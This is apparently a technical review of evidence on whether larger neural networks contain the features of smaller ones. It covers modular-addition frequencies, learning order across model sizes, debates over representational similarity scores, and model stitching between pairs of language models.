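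As a rough model, suppose each neuron draws one of the 11 frequencies at random. A given frequency is then present in a network of $M$ neurons with probability $1-(10/11)^M$, which is 61% for 10 neurons, 85% for 20 and 99% for 50. A wide enough network contains the frequencies of any narrower one simply because it has all 11.

Individual neurons can still differ between narrow and wide networks. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrower networks often carry a weak second frequency, which fades as the network gets wider. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a one-neuron network need not converge to a single frequency. A neuron that carries two frequencies in a narrow network may therefore have no exact counterpart in a wide one, even though the wide network has both frequencies.

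The number of neurons that effectively contribute to the next layer depends heavily on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno et al., 2026) estimates this number in networks that add modulo 31. With the paper's standard method, the estimate was about 154 out of 256 neurons, and only 332 out of 2,048. When every neuron received a training signal of equal strength, nearly all neurons contributed at both widths (254 and 2,046). The networks used the same general algorithm in every case. The effective number varied little between seeds, so it is one of the more repeatable properties of these networks, but it could differ between two models because of their training methods rather than their size.

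Random choices are unusually likely in modular addition. With a prime modulus, multiplying every number by 2 leaves the rules of addition unchanged but turns frequency 3 into frequency 6. All frequencies are therefore equally useful, a case the linear theory leaves undecided. When some frequencies have an advantage, the choice becomes more predictable. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) reports that a simplified network learns the dominant frequencies first when its input encoding makes some frequencies stronger than others. McCracken and colleagues found that networks adding modulo 66 tend to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66. Features of natural language probably differ widely in usefulness, so the order in which they are learned may be less random than in these networks. However, the permutation networks also had unequal options, and chance still affected which ones they learned.

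Any comparison between sizes needs a baseline from retraining at the same size. If networks that add modulo 59 each use 5 of the 29 frequencies, chosen at random, two of them share 17% of their frequencies on average. A researcher who found 17% overlap between one small and one large network might conclude that most features disappear with size, although retraining the small network would give the same result. In the random-draw model for modulus 23, 85% of a 20-neuron network's frequencies would also appear in another 20-neuron network, and 99% would appear in a 50-neuron network. Only the difference of 14 percentage points would be due to size.

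### The order in which small and large models learn

Researchers could also compare networks of different sizes by what they learn first. If a large model passes through the same stages as a small one and then learns more, the small model resembles an early version of the large one. The subset claim then depends on whether the large model keeps the features it had at that stage.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied saved versions of OPT, a family of language models trained on the same data, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Models of different sizes made similar predictions when they had equal perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). The researchers also identified tokens in particular contexts whose perplexity had settled after 10% of a model's training. Tokens that had settled in the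 1.3-billion-parameter model had also settled in larger models, but smaller models were still improving on many of the tokens that had settled in the largest model. The paper describes the larger models' settled tokens as "roughly a superset" of the smaller models'.

This is containment of behaviour rather than of features, and the behaviour is mostly easy, since the settled tokens were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation. About 40% of tokens fitted none of the study's categories.

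In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 short tasks, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or translating a word and then reversing its letters. They recorded when each model first exceeded 80% accuracy on each task. Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which the two models passed this threshold averaged 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

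| First model | Second model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | OLMo-2 13B | 0.93 |
| OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.80 |
| OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 13B | 0.72 |
| OLMo-2 1B | Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 |
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 0.79 |
| Pythia 410M | OLMo-2 13B | 0.64 |

The smallest OLMo-2 model agreed better with a Pythia model of similar size than with the largest model in its own family, even though the two families used different training data. So size seems to affect the order. But the study has no pair of models that differ only in their seed, so it is hard to say how much of the disagreement is noise. The agreement also depends on the fixed accuracy threshold. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a set fraction of its own best accuracy. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a relative threshold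 without being able to do the task.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) includes a baseline from repeated training with different seeds. It compares simple statistics of the training text with the predictions of models that have 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, a model's predictions follow the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences. This happened at every size, and the curves for different seeds were almost identical. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in models of up to 410 million parameters, broad learning phases also stay the same when researchers change the order of the training examples.

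### Where larger models abandon earlier behaviour

In the experiments of Michaelov and colleagues, models' predictions became less like the frequencies of single words and word pairs as training went on, and this decline was greater in larger models. The larger models may have lost the features they had learned for these simple statistics, or may have kept them and given them less influence. Work by Voita and colleagues, which Michaelov and colleagues cite, gives the second explanation some support, since it found more neurons dedicated to particular short word sequences in larger OPT models.

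Xia and colleagues looked for text that small models predict better than large ones. Their first attempts failed because larger models were better even at predicting random tokens and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They then generated text by subtracting the next-token probabilities of a model with 30 billion parameters from those of one with 125 million. The resulting text was grammatical but odd, such as "Fortunately, it wasn't all that great". Larger models predicted these texts worse, and the same was true in a different family of models trained on other data. During training, the model with 1.3 billion parameters first got better at predicting them and then worse, while the smallest model only got better. The smallest model seems to have stopped at a stage that the larger ones passed through.

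Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, identify a rule of thumb that larger models stop using during training and smaller ones keep. They asked the OLMo-2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and fitted a regression to find what best predicted the answers. At first, the models tended to choose the country mentioned more often in the training text. Later they favoured whichever country came first, or last, in the question. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters stayed at this stage. The 13-billion-parameter model began to choose by actual area after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion.

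The fully trained large models thus no longer rely mainly on the rule that governs the small models' answers. This is evidence against the circuit reading for this task, but weaker evidence that any feature has disappeared, because the regression uses only the models' outputs. A model can still represent which country came first without basing its answer on it. In smaller models that Chan and colleagues trained, the preference for frequently mentioned countries weakened but never disappeared, even after the models had learned to compare areas. Those models had only 163 million parameters and learned the task because the researchers added examples of it to the training data, so size is not the only factor in whether a model learns to do more than follow a rule of thumb.

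### Nested, grown and distilled models

The models discussed so far were trained separately. Developers can also build a large model around a small one, so that the large model contains the small one's features by design, at least at the start.

MatFormer, a nested transformer design, trains a single network so that some of the neurons in each feed-forward layer also work as part of a smaller model. The small model's neurons are all in the large one, with the same weights, but their activations match exactly only in the first feed-forward layer. After that, the large model's extra neurons have added their outputs to the residual stream, so the shared neurons receive different inputs. Unlike ordinary training, nested training also optimizes the shared neurons to work well without the others.

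A developer can also grow a trained network by copying every neuron and halving the weights that lead out of both copies. This leaves the outputs unchanged and gives each old neuron two perfect counterparts. Further training can then change these counterparts, and experiments by Sager and colleagues suggest that it may do so even when the network already solves its task. They continued training networks that had learned modular addition, with equal signals for all neurons. The computation spread to many more neurons, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed above 95%. In another experiment, networks with many unused neurons switched from addition to subtraction about twice as fast as networks that used nearly all of theirs, largely by using the spare neurons. Both experiments kept the network's size fixed, but they illustrate how, after growth, old features could spread to new neurons or new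 neurons could take on new computations.

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". In modular addition, the teacher's score for each possible answer $c$ is roughly a sum of terms $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, one for each frequency $k$ it uses. A student that copies only the teacher's final answers can use any frequencies, but one that reproduces all the scores must also reproduce the frequencies in them. Distillation on full scores can therefore make a student's features resemble its teacher's more closely than the features of a small model trained on its own would, so a match between student and teacher is weak evidence that separately trained models share features.

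## Comparing whole representations across sizes

Researchers don't know the features of most trained models in advance, but they can still compare two models by giving both the same inputs and computing a single score for how similar their activations are. The best-known result is that models become more similar as they get larger, but since early 2026 researchers have disputed how much of that increase in similarity is real.

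### Four similarity scores

Suppose two models process the same $n$ inputs. Let $X$ be the table of the first model's activations, with one row per input and one column for each of the $d_X$ dimensions, and let $Y$ be the same for the second model. We subtract each column's mean from its entries.

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first keeps only the directions in which each model's activations vary most. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each model, along which the activations correlate most strongly. It repeats this step, keeping each new pair uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until one model has no directions left. The score is the average correlation over the $r$ pairs, $\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i$, where $\rho_i$ is the correlation for pair $i$.

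Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly every dimension of one model varies with every dimension of the other. The denominator rescales this so that a model compared with itself scores 1.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, computes the distance between each model's activations for every pair of inputs. The score is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of distances. It is 1 if both models rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar.

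Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest inputs. If $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$ are the $k$ nearest neighbours of input $i$ in each model, the score is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Rotating a model's activation space changes none of these scores, so they cannot test the unit reading. Other changes affect some of the scores but not others. Suppose one model has two independent features of equal strength, and another has the same two but represents one of them three times as strongly. SVCCA is 1 because a linear map converts one model's representation exactly into the other's, but CKA is only 0.78 because the relative distances between inputs differ.

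### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and learn from more data and tasks. They grouped 78 vision models by how many tasks from a standard benchmark each could solve, and found that neighbour overlap was highest within the most capable group. They also gave images to vision models and the matching Wikipedia captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions agreed with a vision model's neighbours among the images.

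One proposed explanation is the capacity hypothesis. If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to express it, and so to converge on it. Two small models may each learn a different approximation of it.

This explanation does not imply the subset claim and may count against it. If "each weak model is weak in its own way", as Huh and colleagues put it, small models have peculiarities, and there is no obvious reason to expect a larger model to share them. Their experiments compared models of similar ability with one another, and language models with vision models, rather than a small model with a larger one of the same kind, so they don't settle this.

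### How width and depth inflate the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common.

One cause is width. In two unrelated models, the true covariance between a dimension of one and a dimension of the other is zero, but a sample of $n$ inputs always shows some by chance. If every dimension has variance 1, the squared covariance averages $1/(n-1)$. CKA's numerator adds up $d_X d_Y$ of these terms, one for each pair of dimensions, and dividing by the denominator gives unrelated models a score that grows roughly as $d/n$. If the dimensions are independent and normally distributed and the models are equally wide, the score is about $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 inputs, two such models would score about 0.09 if they had 100 dimensions each, 0.5 if they had 1,000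 and 0.8 if they had 4,000.

Width also inflates CKA between models that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that, with a fixed number of inputs, CKA approaches 1 as width grows, whatever the true similarity. In their example, a true CKA of 0.25 would be measured as about 0.63 when the width equals the number of inputs, and as about 0.85 when the width is four times that number.

Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If each model's $k$ neighbours are drawn independently from the other $n-1$ inputs, the two sets share $k^2/(n-1)$ on average, so the score is $k/(n-1)$. For $k=10$ and $n=1000$ this is about 0.01 at any width. In simulations, RSA's chance level also stayed near zero, and SVCCA's barely changed with width because SVCCA first reduces both models to a few directions.

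Depth is the other cause. Researchers usually don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. The effect applies to every similarity measure, including neighbour overlap.

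### What remained after correction

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one picture line up with the other model's activations for an unrelated caption. They apply the same shuffle to every layer, search all pairs of layers again and record the highest score. After several hundred shuffles they set a threshold $\tau$ that unrelated models would exceed only 5% of the time, and rescale the real score $s$:

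$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.5 if the threshold is 0.2, but only 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For neighbour overlap with $k=10$, the correlation barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.84. The correction therefore removed most of the growth in global similarity, but all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance by both measures.

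Agreement on local distances was also mostly indistinguishable from chance, as measured by a version of CKA that counts only very close inputs and is sensitive to exactly how close they are. Two models may agree on which pictures of wolves are nearest to a picture of a husky without agreeing on how near they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry.

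Even the neighbours that two models share may have little more than a broad category in common, because the ten nearest among 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, drew neighbours from larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, but it stayed stable when $k$ grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently.

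That conclusion may not apply to two language models of different sizes, since Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models trained on the same kind of input persisted as the collection grew. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) report a similar difference in *From Plato to Aristotle*. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but overlap between language models with 410 million parameters that differed only in their random seed hardly changed.

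### Replies to the correction

Neighbour overlap is local and compares which inputs are close, while CKA is global and compares numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After the same correction, the overlap between two models' trees still grew with model size, much as neighbour overlap did.

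Requiring the distances to match as well weakened the agreement at both scales. Under a moderately strict requirement, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value and the tree score 35%. As the requirement tightened, both scores rose less with model size. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

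The tree may not be a very global measure, though. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by two models' trees. The other links also matched more often than chance, but their rate of matching showed no clear trend with model size.

They object mainly to the correction itself. They show that the chance level of CKA for a pair of layers depends on how many directions the activations effectively spread over, rather than on width as such. The average CKA after shuffling is $\sqrt{p_X p_Y}/(n-1)$, where $p_X$ and $p_Y$ are the effective dimensions of the two layers. When the correction searches all pairs of layers, its threshold lies close to the highest chance level of any pair, and that pair may not be the one with the highest real score.

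Suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.5 for a small model and 0.6 for a large one, and the threshold for each pair alone is 0.1. The corrected scores are then 0.44 and 0.56. If the large model also has an unrelated layer with many effective dimensions, which raises the threshold for the whole search to 0.35, its corrected score falls to 0.38. The large model then appears less similar than the small one, even though its best pair of layers has not changed.

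Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models by computing the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA with each vision model, averaged over the vision models:

| Family | Parameters | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
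| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the chance level. At a fixed middle or final layer, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. Searching all the layers could therefore have removed the trend, so it remains unclear whether global similarity grows with size.

The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Only three sizes were available in LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. Correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum should have avoided the problem, but it also reversed the trend in LLaMA-1, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction. The two groups also got different results with a version of CKA whose chance level is zero by construction. Gröger and colleagues found that its correlation with ability fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after correction,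 while Shi and colleagues found that its trend within each family changed by at most 0.06.

Neighbour overlap has held up better than CKA, but it also depends on how the activations are preprocessed. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values. With clipping, neighbour overlap at the middle layers of BLOOMZ correlated with model size at 0.84. When Shi and colleagues skipped clipping and only scaled each activation vector to the same length, the correlation was −0.92.

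### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared 162 vision models with one another and found that agreement between them did not grow with model size. They gave each model 22,248 photographs of objects and computed how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. A dimension might have high values for animals, for instance, or for red things. They matched the dimensions of every two models one to one and called a dimension universal if it had close matches in many other models.

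A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its number of parameters (0.08) or its accuracy at classifying images (−0.04). Architecture and the amount of training data did not explain it either. When people looked at the photographs with the highest values on each of the most universal dimensions, they could usually see what the photographs had in common, most often a kind of object. They found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions. But a dimension's universality was unrelated to how much it contributed to the model's table of similarities, so the dimensions that few models share are not just minor noise.

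If larger models kept all the features of smaller ones and added others, a small model's features should recur in models of every size, while a large model's additions should recur only in other large models. Average universality should then fall as models get larger. It did not fall, but this is weak evidence against the subset claim. Mahner and colleagues reduced every model to 50 dimensions, so a larger model's additional features could be counted only if they displaced or merged with others. One-to-one matching also makes a feature that splits in two look less universal than it is.

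### What a high score leaves open

All four scores are symmetric, so even perfect measurement would not show which model lacks something. In the following cases, a small model has 100 independent features of equal strength, and the scores are what unlimited data would give if SVCCA kept every direction:

| Features of the large model | CKA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, and 300 others | 0.50 | 1.00 |
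| 90 of the 100, and no others | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 90 of the 100, and 310 others | 0.45 | 0.90 |

CKA gives its lowest scores when the large model has many features of its own. It is much higher for a model that lacks ten of the small model's features than for a large model that has them all along with many others. RSA behaves similarly because the extra features change the distances between inputs. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) consider the extreme case of a giant model that combines the representations of all other systems. They predict that the model as a whole would match any one system poorly, and that only subspaces inside it would match well.

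SVCCA comes closer to testing the linear reading because it averages over the directions of whichever model has fewer. It gives 1 when the large model contains all the small one's directions, but also when the large model has fewer directions and the small one contains them all. In practice, SVCCA discards directions in which activations vary little, so it can miss a feature that the large model represents weakly.

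CKA can stay high with even more features missing when features differ in strength. Suppose ten of the small model's features have ten times the variance of the other 90, and the large model has only those ten. CKA squares the variances, so the ten strong features contribute 1,000 of the total 1,090, and the score is $\sqrt{1000/1090}$, or about 0.96, although 90% of the features are missing. Missing rare features are especially hard to detect with CKA, because a feature that is active on one input in a thousand has very little variance unless its activations are unusually strong.

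## Connecting a small and a large model with a linear map

Under the linear reading, a linear map plus a constant turns the large model's activations into the small model's. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models trained on the same data express one universal set of features in different linear combinations, so such maps exist between models of every size. Researchers can test for such a map by fitting one and running the rest of the small model on its output. Unlike a similarity score, this test runs in one direction, from the large model to the small one, so in principle it can distinguish containment from partial overlap.

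### Stitching one network to another

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They connected the lower layers of one trained image classifier to the upper layers of another with a simple layer, called the stitch, and trained only that layer. If the combined network still classifies well, the first network's activations seem to contain the information that the second network's upper layers use, in a form that a simple map can convert.

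Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as the error of the combined network minus the error of the network that supplied the upper layers. For two image classifiers that differed only in their random seed and training sample, the penalty was close to zero at every layer. When they varied the width, the lower layers of a wide network improved a narrower one, but not the other way round, as expected if the narrower network's features are a subset of the wide one's. They also point out that a stitch, unlike CKA, can discard additional dimensions, so a large model's extra features don't raise the penalty.

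However, the result depends on how researchers train the stitch. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways. Task loss matching adjusts the stitch until the combined network gives the right answers. Direct matching fits it to reproduce the second network's activations and takes no account of the answers. Bansal and colleagues used task loss matching, which later studies found too lenient:

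- Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, got high accuracy by feeding a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another, although the two layers should do different work.
- Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, stitched networks to themselves. Task loss matching picked out a layer as most similar to itself only 64% of the time in one type of image classifier and 24% in another. Direct matching always did. They attribute the failures to stitches that produce activations unlike any the receiving network normally has, but which still lead to the right answer.
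- Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched even clustered random noise into image classifiers.

So the wide networks of Bansal and colleagues may have improved the narrow ones without containing their features. This would happen if the wide network had computed more of the right answer by that layer and the stitch passed the result on in any form the narrow network could use.

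### Three pairs of language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used direct matching on three pairs of language models, each from a single family. If $s$ and $l$ are the small and large models' residual streams at one token, the up map and the down map are

$$T_\uparrow(s) = P_\uparrow s + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(l) = P_\downarrow l + b_\downarrow$$

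Chen and colleagues trained both together to minimise the mean squared error (MSE) in four comparisons:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(s),\,l) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(l),\,s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(s)),\,s) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(l)),\,l)$$

The first two terms reward accurate prediction in each direction. The other two reward maps that undo each other, and with $\alpha = 1$ they have the same weight. For a chosen layer of the small model, the researchers took the layer of the large model with the highest SVCCA score. They trained the maps on web text, then ran one model up to its chosen layer, mapped the activations across, and let the other model finish the computation. This gave the following next-token losses on new text, with the increase over the model that finishes the computation:

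| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Large to small | Small to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 4.21 (+17%) | 3.99 (+27%) |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.35 (+9.1%) | 3.08 (+11%) |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.73 (+8.3%) | 3.28 (+39%) |

Mapping activations from the large model to the small one made the small model's predictions worse in all three pairs, so the linear reading does not hold exactly at these layers. With mapped activations, the small model gave the correct next token a geometric average of 54% of its usual probability in the Pythia pair, 76% in the GPT-2 pair and 81% in the Gemma pair. These are substantial drops, but the maps clearly carry most of what the small model needs. For comparison, a model that guessed evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8.

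Mapping from the small model to the large one should increase loss even if the subset claim is true, because the small model's activations lack whatever the large model has added. The percentage increase was indeed larger in this direction for every pair. But in the GPT-2 pair, the combined model's loss of 3.08 is almost exactly the small model's own loss. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model limits the combined model's performance, which would make the small-to-large direction look worse whether or not the large model contains the small one's features. Only the Gemma pair has a large gap between the two directions, and there the combined model performs far worse than either model alone.

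*Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) also compares the two directions, using 101 pairs of models from different families on data from a single survey. The overlap between nearest neighbours rose by an average of 0.059 after a linear map from the larger model to the smaller one, and by 0.062 after a map in the other direction. Mapping from the larger model therefore worked no better, but the study first reduced every model to 256 dimensions, which could have removed much of what only the larger models represent.

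### Other possible causes of the shortfall

The layers may not correspond. The small model may have a feature at its chosen layer that the large model computes a little later or has already erased. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which the contents of one layer of a shallow network are spread across several consecutive layers of a deeper one. A regression on several of the large model's layers at once would allow for this, but Chen and colleagues used one layer at a time. They also chose that layer by SVCCA, a symmetric measure, rather than by how well it predicted the small model.

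The results weakly suggest that the choice of layers matters. The Gemma layers are at almost the same relative depth (77% and 79% of the way through), the GPT-2 layers are at 50% and 42%, and the Pythia layers are at 50% and 33%. The large-to-small penalty increases with this gap in depth, from Gemma to GPT-2 to Pythia. With only three pairs, which also differ in size and training, this could easily be a coincidence.

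Squared-error training may also be part of the problem. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that direct matching can be too strict because it ignores which directions the later layers use. This matters less for an exact least-squares fit, because the map with the smallest total squared error also gives the best linear estimate of every individual direction, however little that direction varies. But these estimates shrink toward the average when the prediction is imperfect. If the large model's activations predict a feature with a correlation of 0.7, the mapped feature has on average only about half its proper strength ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), and the small model's later layers may not respond to it as usual. Training on next-token loss could correct the strength, but it would bring back the problem of leniency.

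Chen and colleagues' maps are not exact least-squares fits. Chen and colleagues trained them with gradient descent, which is slow to fit directions with little variance. The fourth term of the loss is also lower when the down map preserves whatever varies most in the large model. Suppose the small model has a single feature, and the large model has that feature and an unrelated one with ten times the variance. A perfect down map would copy the first and ignore the second, but the total loss is lower if the map mixes in some of the second. Chen and colleagues found that the last two terms made the maps work better, so this is probably not the main cause of the penalty. But it means the penalty could be above zero even if the linear reading were exactly true.

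Superposition is another possible cause, since it can make the linear reading fail even when the large model has all of the small model's features.

### The missing same-size control

Chen and colleagues do not report stitching models of the same size that differ only in their random seed. If stitching two such copies of Pythia 70M also gave a 17% penalty, the penalty between the 160M and 70M models would not be evidence that the difference in size matters.

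The closest substitute in language models is *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), which compared nine versions of Pythia 70M trained from different seeds. A sparse autoencoder trained on one version failed on the others, and in most inner layers its reconstructions were worse than always predicting the average activation. After a single rotation of the activations, the autoencoder explained between 85% and 99% of the variance. McCann concludes that the versions compute the same function in rotated coordinates.

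The evidence for shared features is weaker than those percentages suggest. In a much smaller model in the same study, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 94% to 98%, so a high score may show little more than that the rotated activations vary in the right directions. When McCann compared how strongly each dictionary feature fired on the same text in two versions of Pythia, the average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer. A general linear map has more freedom than a rotation and might do better. McCann did not measure the next-token loss of stitched models. Some of the shortfall in the Pythia pair would probably exist even if the two models were the same size.

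*NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of equal width and depth but different design, a transformer based on Pythia 6.9B and a recurrent network called RWKV. On new text, linear maps between corresponding layers explained about half the variance (49% in one direction and 54% in the other). The models also differ in their later training, so this comparison is not a proper control either, but it does show that a linear map can miss much of the variance when neither model is larger.

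### Why the round trip is weak evidence

Chen and colleagues also mapped the small model's activations into the large model's space and back. This raised the small model's loss by less than 1% in every pair, which may look like good evidence that the large model can represent everything the small one does.

The large model's activation space does have room for the small model's features, but it would have room for almost any other features too. A linear map from the 512 dimensions of Pythia 70M to the 768 of Pythia 160M can be undone unless it maps some direction to zero, and even a random map almost never does that. The training loss also rewards the two maps for undoing each other. Most importantly, the round trip never runs the large model. It takes activations from the small model, multiplies them by two matrices, adds constants, and returns them to the small model, so none of the large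 model's own features are involved.

The opposite round trip, from large to small and back, is harder because it has to pass through fewer dimensions. It raised the large model's loss by 4.7% for Pythia, 1.4% for GPT-2 and 13% for Gemma. Most of what the large model's later layers need therefore fits into as many dimensions as the small model has, but again the small model never runs in this test. In the GPT-2 pair, the down map preserved nearly everything the medium model needed, yet feeding the same mapped activations to the small model raised its loss by 9.1%. The activations seem to contain plenty of information about the text, but not quite in the form that the small model's layers use.

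### Which features carried over

Chen and colleagues also tested which features the maps preserve, since an average loss doesn't show this. They took the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the small model and used the two maps to give each one a counterpart in the large model. To determine when a counterpart is active, they mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space and ran the autoencoder's encoder on them. They got the counterpart's direction by mapping the original feature's direction into the large model's space.

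They then compared each feature with its counterpart using attribution scores. At each token $t$, the score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i(t) = f_i(t)\; v_{i,\,\mathrm{next}(t)}$$

where $f_i(t)$ is the feature's strength and $v_{i,\,\mathrm{next}(t)}$ is how much its direction directly raises the output for the token that actually comes next. The attribution correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two models' scores over many tokens. It is high only if the feature is active in the same places and pushes the prediction the same way, which guards against pairs that fire together but have different effects. However, it leaves out anything a feature does by way of later layers, and for a feature in the middle of a model that could be most of its effect.

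The researchers used a simple automatic method to sort the features into structural and semantic ones. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar but unrelated content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". If a feature was consistently active across the versions of a sentence, such as one for the last comma in a list, they counted it as structural. They counted all others, such as a feature for food, as semantic. The method makes some mistakes. For example, it counts a feature for the word "But" as structural because the rewriting leaves that word unchanged.

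Between GPT-2 small and medium, structural features carried over consistently, while semantic features tended to carry over either well or hardly at all. The Pythia and Gemma pairs showed a somewhat similar pattern. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models keep the core mechanisms for language and use their extra dimensions to represent increasingly specific meanings.

That suggestion explains what the large model adds, but not why some of the small model's features didn't carry over. Splitting those features into more specific ones wouldn't explain it either, because a linear map can add the specific features back together. The large model may have dropped these features, or may represent them at another layer or in a way that no linear map can recover.

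The semantic features may also be missing because of how the maps were trained. Chen and colleagues note that structural features are active more often and so account for more of the variance, which means training puts more pressure on the maps to preserve them. This would make no difference to an exact least-squares fit, but it could affect maps trained by gradient descent with round-trip terms. Solving the regression exactly and checking whether the missing semantic features return would help separate these explanations.

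Chen and colleagues also examined a few features with known functions. Two "entropy features" in GPT-2 small write largely into directions that the output layer barely responds to, and their counterparts in GPT-2 medium do the same. Another feature makes an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) attend to the start of the text, which effectively switches the head off. Its counterpart in GPT-2 medium did this to one head but had the opposite effect on another, so this case only partly supports the circuit reading.

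### Does extra depth add new computation?

The models in each of these pairs also differ in their number of layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, asked whether deeper models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation or spread the same computation over more layers. They fitted a linear map from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48. If the large model computes something new in its extra layers, the small model's activations should predict those layers poorly. If it spreads the same computation over more layers, each of its layers should be easiest to predict from the small model's layer at the same relative depth.

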